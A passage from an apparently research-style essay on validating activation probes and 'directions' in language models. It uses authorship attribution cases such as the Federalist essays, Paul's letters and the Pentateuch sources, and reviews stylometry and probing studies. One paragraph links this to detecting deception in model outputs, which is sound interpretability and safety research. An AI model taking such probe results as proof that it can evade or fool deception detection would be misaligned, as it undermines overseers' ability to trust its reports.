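Evidence from content has a similar weakness. If references to church offices helped persuade scholars that the Pastorals are late, a direction that detects mentions of bishops and deacons will match their conclusion. Similarly, a direction that detects the name "Cyrus" will date Isaiah 45 correctly even if it doesn't track how Hebrew changed. The scholars' conclusion about Isaiah can still be sound, because Cyrus's dates are known from other sources.

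### External labels and graded opinion

Using only cases with external evidence can avoid this circularity. The undisputed *Federalist* essays and the Ajar novels qualify, and so do the works of Eliot and Gaskell, whose manuscripts and dealings with publishers survive. If a direction agrees with an attribution based on a contract or a confession, the scholars' use of the same stylistic signs cannot explain the agreement. The test still needs controls for subject and memorisation, especially with a hoax as famous as Gary's.

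Restricting a test to the firmest labels can also leave too few works. For Paul, it would leave the seven undisputed letters on one side and Hebrews on the other. A direction would have a 1/8 (0.125) chance of scoring Hebrews lowest of the eight by luck, even if the researcher needed none of the eight to build the direction. Adding the three Pastorals to the non-Pauline side gives 330 ways to assign the labels, so the chance of separating the two sides perfectly by luck falls to 0.003. But the added labels are less certain, because more than a fifth of Foster's respondents thought Paul wrote each of the Pastorals, and the case against them relies on style.

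Researchers can also include the disputed letters without assuming who wrote them, by using the degree of expert agreement as a scale instead of labelling each text "yes" or "no". If each "uncertain" counts as half a "yes", support for Paul's authorship among Foster's respondents is 99% or more for the seven undisputed letters, 73% for 2 Thessalonians, 68% for Colossians, 49% for Ephesians, 33 to 35% for the Pastorals and 4% for Hebrews. Researchers can then compare this ranking with the ranking of the letters by their scores on a direction.

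A good match would show that the direction responds to something that also affects expert opinion, but not that it tracks Paul's authorship. The 49% for Ephesians measures disagreement among scholars, and if Paul wrote the letter, a perfect direction would place it beside Romans. An intermediate score has a natural meaning in the text only where experts mean that Paul contributed part of the wording. Scores on the scale also depend on which experts are asked, and their verdicts still rest partly on style. The scale is most useful for comparing a direction with simple baselines such as word counts.

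In the table below, A marks cases where specialists agree and external evidence supports their view. B marks cases where agreement is strong but the evidence is either mixed or internal and not mainly based on style. C marks cases that can be used to measure how well a direction agrees with experts, but not to show that it is correct. D marks cases that are unsuitable as an answer key.

| Case | Present agreement | Main evidence | Grade | Use in a test |
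|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed *Federalist* essays | Nearly complete | External: both authors' lists | A | Authorship, with subjects matched |
| Gary as Ajar | Nearly complete since 1981 | External: confession, witnesses, contract | A | Authorship across a deliberate change of style |
| Disputed *Federalist* essays | Strong for Madison; some argue for joint work | Mixed: rival lists, whereabouts, content, word counts | B | A follow-up to the undisputed essays |
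| Donation of Constantine | Complete on forgery; eighth or ninth century debated | Mixed: silence of the record, anachronisms, Latin | B | One trial in a larger dating test |
| Isaiah 40–55 later than Isaiah | Strong, with a conservative minority | Internal: references to events of known date | B | Dating, with names masked |
| Mark before Matthew and Luke | Strong, with a minority for Matthew | Internal: comparison of parallel passages | B | Direction of copying |
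| Seven letters of Paul against Hebrews | Nearly complete | Internal: style, theology, circumstances | C | The two ends of a graded scale |
| Priestly against non-Priestly material | Strong on the division; boundaries debated | Internal: contradictions, formulas, vocabulary | C | Agreement with experts on core passages |
| 2 Thessalonians, Colossians, Ephesians | Divided | Internal: theology, style, overlap with other letters | C | The middle of a graded scale |
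| The Pastorals | Majority against Paul | Internal: style, church offices, theology | C | The lower part of a graded scale |
| J against E, and the classical dates | Contested since the 1970s | Internal: names for God, repeated stories, style | D | None |

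## What word counts alone recover

A direction has to beat simple methods from *stylometry*, the statistical study of habits of wording. Most of these methods count words. They do very well on some texts, but word counts depend on a text's subject and genre as well as its author.

### Odds from small words

Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 study of *The Federalist* is the classic example. Words such as "war", "executive" and "legislature" vary with the topic, so they relied mainly on function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which every topic requires. One of the most useful was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison only about once per five thousand.

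With these rounded rates, a 2,000-word essay should contain about 6 uses of "upon" if Hamilton wrote it and 0.4 if Madison did. The simplest model, the Poisson distribution, treats each occurrence as independent. If m occurrences of a word are expected, the probability that it never appears is e^−m. The probability that the essay contains no "upon" is therefore e^−6, or 0.0025, if Hamilton wrote it and e^−0.4, or 0.67, if Madison did. The second figure is 270 times the first, so a researcher who began with even odds would favour Madison by 270 to 1 after finding no "upon" in the essay.

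The same model gives a score for any number of occurrences:

log odds for Hamilton = 2.71 × (number of times "upon" occurs) − 5.6

The weight 2.71 is the natural logarithm of 15, the ratio between the two rates, and 5.6 is the difference between the two expected counts. Two occurrences give a score of −0.18, which is nearly even, and three give 2.5, or about 12 to 1 for Hamilton. Each further word adds a term to the score. If a second word favours Madison by 3 to 1 and a third favours Hamilton by 2 to 1, the 270 to 1 for Madison becomes 405 to 1. The total is a weighted sum plus an offset, like the score of a linear probe, so the weights define a direction in a space with one axis for each word.

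Odds of 270 to 1 are too high because a writer's rate varies from essay to essay. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this with the negative binomial distribution, which spreads the likely counts more widely. With an invented but moderate amount of variation (a shape parameter of 3 for both men), the chance that Hamilton would not use "upon" in an essay rises to 0.037, and the odds for Madison fall to about 19 to 1. In their final analysis, which used thirty words, Madison was still more likely than Hamilton to have written each of the twelve disputed essays, though the evidence was weakest for No. 55.

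Without that allowance, a test of word counts can wrongly suggest that two people wrote one author's novels. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (Savoy, 2026) compares Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist* with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which he wrote some thirty years later. If Dickens had used "the" at a steady rate, *Edwin Drood* would contain between 5,041 and 5,256 instances, but it contains 4,247. "I", "is" and "was" failed the same test.

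*The Federalist* was also an unusually favourable case. The study had only two candidate authors, who wrote for the same series in the same months and left plenty of undisputed prose. Biblical texts rarely offer any of these advantages.

### Luke, Acts and borrowed wording

Savoy mainly asks whether one person wrote both the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles, as virtually all scholars believe. Both books address a man named Theophilus, and Acts refers to an earlier book. The few doubters point to differences in wording. The Greek connective *te* ("and") appears 9 times in Luke and 151 times in Acts, although the books are almost equally long.

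Savoy measured the distance between books with Burrows' Delta, a standard tool in stylometry. Delta scores how often a text uses each of the most common words, in standard deviations above or below the average for the whole collection. The distance between two texts is the average gap between their scores. If three words score 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 in one text and 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1 in another, the gaps are 0.6, 0 and 0.9, and Delta is 0.5.

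Savoy compared word counts across ten New Testament books, using eleven vocabulary sizes from 50 to 800 words. The closest book to Acts was always Luke, which is good evidence for a common author because the other three Gospels were also in the comparison. But the closest book to Luke was always Matthew, and Acts became the closest only after Savoy removed Matthew and Mark.

Savoy had good reason to remove them. Luke shares about 41% of its content with both Matthew and Mark, often in the same words, because some of the writers copied from others. But Savoy knew this from earlier scholarship and could not have learned it from the word counts. Without that knowledge, the same procedure would have picked Matthew's author as the most likely author of Luke.

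A second method cut the books into pieces of 5,000 words and checked whether pieces of Luke and Acts resembled one another more than they resembled John, Revelation and four of Paul's letters. This confirmed a single author in nearly all the settings, though Savoy reports that it always did. With the fifty most common four-character strings and one of the distance measures, the score was 0.28, far below the 0.8 that Savoy required. With a hundred or more features, every average was above that threshold.

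### The Priestly source and its furniture

Scholars identify the Priestly source of the Pentateuch partly by its style, so word counts should find it easily. In *A Statistical Exploration of Text Partition Into Constituents*, Yoffe, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program would divide Genesis and Exodus as scholars do without seeing their labels. They represented short runs of verses by their words or by grammatical categories such as noun and verb, then used k-means clustering to sort the runs into two groups by similarity. The scholars' labels still influenced the reported result, because the researchers tried many phrase lengths and numbers of verses per run and reported the combination that agreed best with the labels.

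Using words, agreement with the scholars' labels was 73% in Genesis and 89% in Exodus. These figures average the success rates on Priestly and non-Priestly verses, so a random division would score about 50%, but the best of many random attempts would score higher. To measure how much higher, the researchers slid the scholars' labels along each book and repeated the whole search for each shift. This kept the blocks of Priestly text the same length but put them in the wrong places. Using the grammatical categories, they obtained p-values of 0.08 for Genesis and 0.06 for Exodus. They call their results statistically significant, although neither value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test was cautious because they first subtracted a standard deviation from the real score.

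In Genesis, numbers, "year", "generations" and the names in family trees distinguished the Priestly group, while "Joseph", "Pharaoh" and "Egypt" distinguished the other group. In Exodus, the Priestly words included "acacia wood", "pure gold", "curtain" and "cubit", from the instructions for building the Tabernacle, Israel's portable shrine. Most of the Priestly verses that the program grouped correctly in Exodus were in two blocks of 243 and 214 verses, and agreement fell when the researchers removed these blocks. Yoffe and colleagues concluded that their method was sensitive to the subject matter of the two blocks rather than to a style that runs through the whole source.

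Grammatical categories did about as well as words in Exodus, with 87 to 89% agreement, even though they exclude subject vocabulary such as "gold" and "acacia wood". But grammar depends on a passage's purpose as well as its writer's style, so this agreement isn't necessarily evidence of a deeper Priestly style. For example, God's instructions to Moses need second-person verbs ("you shall make"), while stories with a lot of dialogue need "I" and "me".

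In *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis* (2024), Faigenbaum-Golovin, Kipnis and colleagues studied 50 chapters that scholars assign with some confidence to one of three groups: the oldest layer of Deuteronomy, the history that runs from Joshua to Kings, and the Priestly writings. They reduced each word to its dictionary form and replaced every personal name with the same code. For each word, they tested whether its occurrences were split between two texts in proportion to the texts' lengths. If a word occurs ten times in two equally long texts and all ten are in one of them, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. They then used another statistic to test whether the two texts had more of these lopsided words than chance would produce.

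The researchers left out one chapter at a time and assigned it to the most similar group. They excluded 1 Kings 8, which fitted none of the groups, and assigned 41 of the other 49 chapters correctly, or 84%. Labelling every chapter "Priestly" would have scored 45%. The method did best on the Priestly chapters, with 21 of 22 correct, but 13 of the 22 describe the Tabernacle, and the words that distinguished them were again its curtains, boards, rings and cubits. When one of these chapters was left out, twelve on the same subject remained. Masking the names did not remove this shared vocabulary. The method also placed eight of the other nine Priestly chapters correctly, including the creation story in Genesis 1, so Tabernacle vocabulary cannot fully explain the result.

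Yoffe, Segev and Sober (2025), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Approach to Identifying Formulaic Clusters in Textual Data*, ignored vocabulary and looked for formulaic grammar. They used self-information, −log p, which is low for predictable patterns. A pattern with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 carries 4 bits. The program looks for two groups of verses whose grammatical patterns are as predictable as possible within each group. The table shows how many of the settings they tried agreed with scholars at a correlation of at least 85%, where 0% is chance.

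| Book | Division | New method | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Family trees and other narrative | 40% of settings | 15% |
| Exodus | Priestly and non-Priestly | 68% | 30% |
| Leviticus | Priestly and Holiness laws | 46% | 30% |

The method passed the Genesis test, which explicitly concerned genre rather than source. Genre could also explain its success in Exodus, where the Priestly passages are mostly laws and ritual instructions and the rest is mostly narrative. Leviticus is a better test of source because both of its parts are mostly laws. Even there, the Priestly phrases came from recurring procedures for sacrifice ("all the fat", "before the LORD") and the Holiness phrases from the openings of speeches ("And the LORD spoke to Moses"). Which part appeared more formulaic depended on the length of the phrases and the number of verses per run.

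Genre and authorship are also hard to separate outside the Pentateuch. Libby (2015), in *Disentangling Authorship and Genre in the Greek New Testament*, reviews decades of stylistic research outside biblical studies and reports that, in mixed-genre collections, genre usually accounts for more of the variation in style than authorship does. Authorship and genre may also be correlated, so some of the variation could be due to either. Libby argues that if the New Testament is similar, earlier studies that did not test for genre have almost certainly confused genre with authorship. Laken (2018), in *An Authorship Study on the Letters of Saint Paul*, considers it virtually impossible to separate the two effects when comparing, for example, a letter with a novel. The obvious remedy is to compare letters only with letters.

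### Paul in passages of a hundred words

Beijen and de Heide (2025), in *Authorship Verification of the Disputed Pauline Letters through Deep Learning*, did compare letters with letters. They trained a small neural network to decide whether Paul wrote a Greek passage of about 100 words. The network processes the words in order, forwards and backwards, so it can learn from more than counts. The passages came from five of Paul's undisputed letters and from other early Christian letters on similar topics, such as James, 1 Clement and those of Ignatius of Antioch. The researchers masked the authors' names, trained the network on a random 80% of the 549 passages and tested it on the rest. It got 84% right, while always answering "not Paul" would have scored about 55%.

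A random split puts passages from the same letter in both the training set and the test set. Beijen and de Heide therefore also tested the network on four letters left out of its training data. They ran this test once on the plain text and once on a version with every word reduced to its dictionary form.

| Held-out letter | By Paul? | Passages | Right, plain text | Right, dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
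| Galatians | Yes | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Philemon | Yes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 Peter | No | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| Jude | No | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 54 | 38 (70%) | 35 (65%) |

Always answering "Paul" would have scored 54% on these letters. The network therefore learned something that carries over to new letters, but much less than the 84% suggests. Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers deliberately picked difficult non-Pauline letters.

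The most detailed criticism is Rosa's (2026) blog post *HIPHIL Novum*, named after the journal that published the study. Rosa also wrote *Computational Stylometrics and the Pauline Corpus*, a peer-reviewed article on the limits of such methods. One of Rosa's main objections is that the random split inflates the 84%, and the results for the held-out letters support this. But Rosa also writes that the network classified only 42% of 1 Peter correctly, when it misclassified 42%.

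Rosa trained similar networks and found their results unstable. Changing only the proportion of Pauline to other passages moved the estimated probability that Paul wrote Titus from 14% to 81%. This is a serious objection to using the network on the disputed letters. Beijen and de Heide had themselves urged caution about those results. Another of Rosa's experiments is less damaging, because most scholars think one person wrote 1 Timothy, 2 Timothy and Titus. Labelling the first two as Paul's raised the figure for Titus to 74%, as a good classifier should if the three letters share an author. Rosa takes the increase as proof that the network only returns the assumptions it was given.

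The other main complaint is Rosa's claim that the published code does not run and was written by AI. De Heide denied that AI wrote it, and AI authorship would not make the results wrong. HIPHIL Novum's *Public Statement* (2026) reported no evidence of fraud and no reason to retract the article. It accepted some objections but judged most unsupported or disputed. The journal also admitted that it had never tested whether the results could be reproduced, and it asked the authors to update their code. The journal says it then invited Rosa to submit a formal response, but Rosa says the journal declined one.

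The network assigned most passages of Colossians and 2 Thessalonians to Paul. Laken used counts of vocabulary, syntax and short strings of characters. These counts also separated Pauline from non-Pauline samples fairly well, but Laken cautiously concluded that Paul probably wrote neither letter. Many features can distinguish Romans from James and still give different results for Colossians. Likewise, two directions that both pass a test on settled texts could give different results on all other texts.

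### Whether surface style is the right answer

Suppose a direction identifies the author of 16 out of 20 held-out works, and a count of thirty function words also identifies 16. A sceptic will say that the direction has achieved nothing, because counting small words works as well. A defender can reply that an author's style consists largely of such habits. Hamilton did favour "upon", so a direction that detects this preference has a good reason for identifying him.

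The defender is right, but only about some surface features. Hamilton kept using "upon" from one topic to the next, whereas anyone describing the Tabernacle would mention its curtains. A feature is good evidence of authorship if it persists when a writer changes subject and disappears when another writer covers the original subject. Researchers can check this for Hamilton and Madison, but not properly for the Priestly source, because no rival account of the building of the Tabernacle survives.

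Authorship is a fact about who wrote the words, and habits are only one of its effects. A writer's habits can change, and other people can imitate them. Gary changed his French when he wrote as Ajar, Dickens's rate of "the" fell by a quarter between the two novels, and a parodist of Hamilton could fill a page with "upon". A direction that detects Hamilton's habits therefore detects writing like Hamilton's, whether or not he wrote it. Such a direction is still worth finding, and it may be more useful for predicting the next word than a direction for authorship would be, since a model should give "upon" a high probability in a parody of Hamilton whoever the parodist is.

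The sceptic reads too much into equal scores, because two methods can score the same while failing on different works. If the direction and the word count fail on the same four works, they probably rely on the same writing habits. But if the direction gets those four right and fails on four others, it must be using something else, though that could be the work's subject matter or the model's memory of the book.

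An equal score is also somewhat useful as a check on the method that produced the direction. Mosteller and Wallace screened their words carefully, while a method like difference of means has to pick up authorship from activations that differ in many other ways. If a method could not recover a habit as strong as Hamilton's use of "upon", there would be serious reason to doubt it. But the test is easy, and passing it gives no reason to think that the method can find anything less obvious than a habit.

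Deception is less obvious because it has no surface habits of its own. "The meeting is at noon" is honest if the speaker believes it and deceptive if the speaker knows that the meeting is at ten. The words are identical, so counting them cannot distinguish the two cases. A direction that does distinguish them must use information about what the speaker knows. The more authorship is a matter of surface habits, as the defender argues, the less a success on authorship justifies trusting a direction for deception.

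Settled cases where word counts fail would be more informative. A researcher could first fit the word-count classifier, collect the works of undisputed authorship that it misattributes, and then score those works with the direction. This would take many pairs of authors, because with just four such works, random guessing between two authors would get all four right one time in sixteen.

A method that passed this harder test could still fail to detect deception. If it relies on the most regular difference in wording, it will do well at telling two novelists apart, because that difference may well come from their own styles. But it will do badly at telling lies from truths, where the difference may come from how researchers produced the statements.

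## Authorship read from model activations

The experiments closest to the proposed test cover only parts of it, and they show that a probe meant to identify an author can easily identify a book instead.

### Passages from two novels

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into passages of equal length. They ran the passages through Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers, and recorded the activation of each passage's last token after every layer. In this kind of model a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole passage. They then trained a linear probe to tell Eliot's passages from Woolf's.

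The probe did badly in the early layers, where the last token's activation depends mostly on the token itself, which may be a comma or half a word. Its accuracy rose above 90% with longer passages and deeper layers. Small models from three other developers gave similar results. Accuracy levelled off once the probe could use about 16 of the directions along which the activations vary most. The two novels therefore differ along some of these directions, which makes them an easy test for any method of finding directions.

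They are also a poor test of authorship. The training and test passages came from the same two books, one by each author, so the test can't separate recognizing an author from recognizing a book. One book is about a weaver in an English village, and the other, published 64 years later, is about a London hostess. The probe could have reached 90% by using the period, the setting or the characters' names.

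A second experiment used 13 books, including two or three each by Herman Melville, Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Nathaniel Hawthorne and Woolf. A more flexible, non-linear probe picked the right book for 75% of passages, compared with about 8% for guessing. It confused books by the same author much more often than books by different authors. The rate of confusion within an author was 45.6% for Hawthorne, 44.8% for Woolf, 37.5% for Austen, 13.3% for Twain and 6.6% for Melville, compared with 1.5% to 3.3% for books by other authors.

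Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations reflect style. It does count against character names as the explanation, since Hester Prynne of *The Scarlet Letter* does not appear in *The House of the Seven Gables*. But the confused books also share subjects. Hawthorne's two novels, published a year apart, are both about guilt in old New England, and Austen's three are all about courtship among the English gentry. Melville's two have different subjects, a whaling voyage and a young man's ruin in New York, and the probe seldom confused them. If the probe relied on habits that persist when a writer changes subject, it should have confused Melville's books about as often as Hawthorne's, unless Melville changed his style as well.

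An appendix describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to write novels in a nineteenth-century style on the same six subjects, including guilt, sailing and marriage. A linear probe on Llama's activations could identify which model had written a passage. The labels are certain, the subjects match, and Llama cannot have memorised the novels because they were written after Meta trained it. However, each story has its own characters, and passages from the same story seem to have appeared in both training and testing, so the probe could have relied on the characters to identify the model. Holding out whole stories for testing would prevent this.

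The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 for a novel in Woolf's style, and the probe distinguished the imitation from the real Woolf. This slightly favours directions over habits such as Hamilton's "upon", which a parodist can copy. But a chatbot's imitation is probably much easier to detect than a skilled contemporary's would be.

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) tried to vary style and subject independently in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one anecdote about a bus journey in dozens of styles, while Félix Fénéon's three-line news items cover many subjects in a single ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each and had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's many styles, which gave four groups of texts.

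The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole text, and had a clustering program sort the embeddings into four groups without labels. With the best French embeddings, its groups matched the real ones with a score of 0.85 out of 1. But people wrote two of the real groups and GPT-4o wrote the other two, so part of the match may come from differences between human and machine prose.

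### Shuffled words and translated novels

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether their Eliot–Woolf probe needed normal word order by cutting each passage into blocks of 1, 4 or 32 tokens and shuffling the blocks. Accuracy was 97% with single tokens, 95% with blocks of four and 92% with blocks of 32. It was higher, at 98 to 100%, when they used different block sizes for the two authors, but the probe could then tell the authors apart by how the passages were shuffled.

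Shuffling a passage token by token leaves little more than its word counts, so word counts are enough to tell these two novels apart, though a probe trained on normal text might still use word order. The study did not compare the probe with a word-count classifier or with a baseline like the averaged token lists in *Represented but misread*, which discard word order. If a probe on such averages also scored 97%, the model's 16 layers would have added nothing that the test could detect.

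The translation experiment suggests that surface style does not explain the probe's accuracy. The researchers trained the probe on French passages from Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* and Victor Hugo's *Ninety-Three*, and it correctly sorted 79% of French passages and 82% of passages from the English translations. It cannot have relied on French function words or spelling, because English has neither. Names, places and events survive translation, however, and they are tied more to the books than to the authors. The same probe's accuracy fell to between 63% and 65% on pairs that included Émile Zola's *Germinal*.

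They also computed differences of means in both languages. The French direction from one author to another had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with the English direction, an angle of 60 to 66 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the French and English directions are clearly related but far from identical.

A second book by each author would help to show what that author's books share. A researcher could train the probe on *Madame Bovary* and *Ninety-Three* in French and test it on English translations of *Sentimental Education* and *Les Misérables*. If the probe succeeded, the result would be hard to explain by plot or French wording.

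### Novels withheld from training

Rebecca Hicke and David Mimno held out whole books in *Looking for the Inner Music*. They took single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels published between 1839 and 1937, three by each of 27 authors. They used two of each author's novels for both training and testing, and the third only for testing.

Hicke and Mimno used fine-tuning rather than a probe. They trained language models further, changing the models' weights, to answer with an author's name. Success shows that a model can learn to recognise an author, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represented before this extra training.

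The two best models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Flan-T5-XL, classified more than half of the test sentences correctly by author and did better than two methods based on word counts. On the withheld novels they were about 6.5 times as accurate as guessing. Every method did worse on these novels than on the others, so all of them had partly learned to recognise books rather than authors.

This suggests more strongly than the Eliot–Woolf probe does that language models can pick up something about an author that word counts miss. But single sentences put word counts at a disadvantage, because most function words occur once or not at all in 30 words. The gap could shrink or disappear with whole chapters.

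To find out which clues the models used, Hicke and Mimno altered the test sentences. Masking proper nouns in the withheld novels reduced accuracy by an average of about 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5-XL across this task and a similar one on genre. Removing punctuation or capital letters had a small effect. Masking function words had a large effect, but masking the same number of random words had a larger one. The models therefore did not depend on function words in particular, unlike Mosteller and Wallace's method.

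Shuffling the words also lowered Flan-T5-XL's score sharply, to below that of one of the word-count methods, which ignores word order. The Eliot–Woolf probe was 97% accurate on shuffled tokens, but the two experiments tested different things. Sarfati's team apparently trained a new probe for each kind of shuffled text, so the probe could learn to use whatever clues were left. Hicke and Mimno trained their models on normal sentences and shuffled only the test sentences. Those models had learned to use word order, so their scores could fall even if the words alone were enough to identify the author.

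The tasks also differed in difficulty, since it is easier to separate two novels with different casts and settings by vocabulary than to separate 27 novelists in unfamiliar books. Fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL on shuffled sentences and testing it on shuffled sentences from the withheld novels would show how much of an author's style depends on word order.

In one part of the study, Hicke and Mimno examined activations in the original Flan-T5-XL, which had not been fine-tuned to name authors. For each author, they averaged each word's activations over the training sentences that contained it, to build a profile of how that author uses each word. The fine-tuned model was more accurate for authors whose profiles were further from the average (a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to the average). It was also more accurate for authors whose test sentences more closely matched their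 own profiles (a correlation of 0.66).

The original model's activations therefore contain traces of individual authors. But the profiles gave a similarity of zero to any word an author never used, so they partly measure vocabulary, which word counts capture too. Researchers need experiments that change the activations to find out where in a network such traces arise and whether the model uses them. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) addresses the first of these questions.

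### The *Federalist* essays

The undisputed *Federalist* essays all come from one series, so they lack most of the clues that separate *Silas Marner* from *Mrs Dalloway*. In *From Small to Large Language Models*, Jeong and Rockova (2025) tried to tell Hamilton's essays from Madison's using embeddings from several language models. They averaged the token embeddings in each essay. They then left out one of the 65 undisputed essays at a time, trained a classifier on the other 64, and recorded the probability it gave that Madison had written the omitted essay.

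They appear to have scored the probabilities by mean squared error. If the classifier gives Madison a probability of 0.3 for an essay he wrote, the squared error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. A perfect classifier would score 0. A classifier that ignored the text and always gave Madison's share of the other 64 essays as its probability would score about 0.174.

| Input to the classifier | Error, linear classifier | Error, decision trees |
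|---|---|---|
| Mosteller and Wallace's words, reduced to five groups | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| All words, reduced to ten dimensions | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Counts of all words | 0.113 | 0.110 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4 embeddings | 0.174 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 embeddings | 0.174 | 0.156 |

With a linear classifier, the embeddings from Llama 3 and GPT-4 predicted authorship no better than guessing without the text. The function words did almost perfectly, but they had an advantage because Mosteller and Wallace had chosen them partly for how well they separated these same essays. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison because it uses all the words instead of a hand-picked list, and its result is still far better than that of any of the embeddings.

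Jeong and Rockova argue that language models mainly capture meaning and blur the small words that distinguish Hamilton from Madison. In Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, "upon" and "on" have a cosine similarity of 0.51, but that is still an angle of 59 degrees, enough for a probe to tell them apart. Averaging over all the words in an essay may obscure the difference more. At three uses per thousand words, Hamilton's "upon" would in the simplest case move an essay's average by only 0.3% of the distance between "upon" and the word Madison used instead, while a difference in subject affects many more words.

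The failure doesn't prove that the models lack the information. Plain counts of all words did only slightly better than RoBERTa, and reducing the counts to ten dimensions cut the error from 0.113 to 0.022. With only 64 training essays, it is hard to fit a classifier that picks out a useful direction among thousands of entries. Reducing the embeddings in the same way might have lowered their error too. The Eliot–Woolf probe was trained on far more passages and used only 64 dimensions.

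Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Jeong and Rockova fine-tuned BERT on thousands of sentences by the two men. Its embeddings then separated the undisputed essays perfectly, but the training sentences had come from those essays. The disputed essays fell between the two groups, which the researchers interpret as overfitting.

The *Federalist* result is a reason for caution about the novels, because a probe that does very well on two novels by different authors may do badly on two authors who write about the same subjects.

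### One model per author

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch for each of eight authors, using about 643,000 tokens of that author's work and leaving out one book. They then measured each model's cross-entropy loss on the omitted books. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

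In each of ten runs with different training samples, the model trained on an author's work had the lowest loss on that author's omitted book, so choosing the author whose model had the lowest loss was right every time. The researchers had changed all letters to lower case and removed chapter headings and publishers' text, which eliminated many quirks of the editions that could have helped identify the author. Some omitted books were still close to the training books. For example, the list of Melville's works counts the two volumes of *Mardi*, a single novel, as separate books.

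Their test on the Oz series controls for subject unusually well, because both candidate authors wrote about the same imaginary country. L. Frank Baum created the series, and the fifteenth book first appeared under his name, but the accepted view now is that Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series, wrote it. The researchers trained one model on Baum's undisputed Oz books and another on Thompson's, and Thompson's model had the lower loss on the fifteenth book. The two models also gave the correct author for one non-Oz book by each writer.

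The researchers then retrained the models on altered texts. When they replaced all content words with a marker, leaving only function words, the models reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. The models distinguished six with only content words, and three with every word replaced by its part of speech. Because the models were trained on the altered texts, unfamiliar input can't explain the lower scores, though it could in Hicke and Mimno's experiment. Function words and content words both carried information about the author, and parts of speech alone carried much less.

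Stropkay and colleagues compared losses and did not look for directions. Their models would still be good for testing one, because the researchers know exactly what each model was trained on.

### Distance from Paul

*The Neural Scribe*, a pilot study published as a web page, cuts the letters of Paul into 150-word passages and embeds them with a model for ancient Greek. It takes the average embedding of the passages from the seven undisputed letters as the centre. It then measures how far the passages of each other letter lie from that centre, in standard deviations above the average distance for the undisputed passages, and compares the results with estimates of how many scholars reject Paul's authorship.

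| Letter | Scholars who reject Paul's authorship (estimate) | Distance from Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Colossians | 40% | 0.24 |
| 2 Thessalonians | 50% | −0.22 |
| Ephesians | 60% | −0.03 |
| 1 Timothy | 80% | 0.79 |
| 2 Timothy | 80% | 0.11 |
| Titus | 80% | 1.11 |
| Hebrews | 100% | 1.21 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.704, with a p-value of 0.077. The distance sometimes falls as the rejection rate rises, although the page describes the trend as monotonic. Colossians has the lowest rejection rate but is further from Paul than 2 Thessalonians, Ephesians and 2 Timothy.

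The result is weak evidence either way, because the rejection rates are rough and the correlation depends heavily on how a single letter is treated. Only 12% of the scholars in Foster's survey rejected 2 Thessalonians, and they doubted it less than they doubted Colossians. Swapping those two letters in the ranking raises the correlation to 0.82 and lowers the p-value to about 0.025. Removing Hebrews from the original figures instead lowers the correlation to 0.52 and raises the p-value to about 0.3.

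Hebrews also has the vocabulary least like Paul's. Its word-frequency similarity to the undisputed letters is 0.82, the lowest of the seven. The highest is 0.97, for 2 Thessalonians, which is also the closest letter by embedding distance, so the two methods agree on the most and least similar letters. *The Neural Scribe* nevertheless concludes that embeddings capture what word counts miss, because all the word-frequency similarities look high. A fair comparison would put both measures on the same scale, relative to how much Paul's own letters differ from one another.

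The study gives very small p-values for individual letters, such as 0.0007 for 1 Timothy, but these are calculated as if the passages were independent, when each one shares half its words with the next. The study also lacks a known positive case, because the undisputed letters define the centre and so their average distance from it is zero by construction. Recomputing the centre without Galatians, then measuring how far Galatians is from it, would show whether a genuine letter can look as distant as 1 Timothy.

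### Memory of the text and knowledge of the scholarship

Language models can also identify an author because they have memorized the book. Before fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Hicke and Mimno prompted it with each test sentence, said the sentence was in its training data, and asked for the author's name. It named the right author for 33% of the sentences overall, 88% of those by Charles Dickens, and 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a less famous novelist. Accuracy was higher for authors with longer Wikipedia pages. Flan-T5-XL named the right author for only one of the 8,181 sentences.

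The Dickens figure may overstate how much Llama had memorized. The prompt required a guess, and a model that answers "Charles Dickens" by default will score very well on Dickens. The fine-tuned models had such defaults, since most of their wrong answers named one of a few authors, often George Gissing. However, a default cannot explain the 33%, because any fixed answer would be right only one time in 27.

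The models may also have named the correct author by recognizing style. Hicke and Mimno assumed that the original models were unlikely to have a stylistic profile of each author, so they interpreted a high proportion of correct names as evidence of memory. The assumption is reasonable for their purposes, but someone testing an authorship direction can't rely on it, because the test is meant to find out whether the model has such a profile.

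Even modest memory could produce an impressive result. Suppose a direction responds only to memory. If the model recognises a share r of the passages, and the direction in effect guesses between two authors on the rest, its accuracy will be

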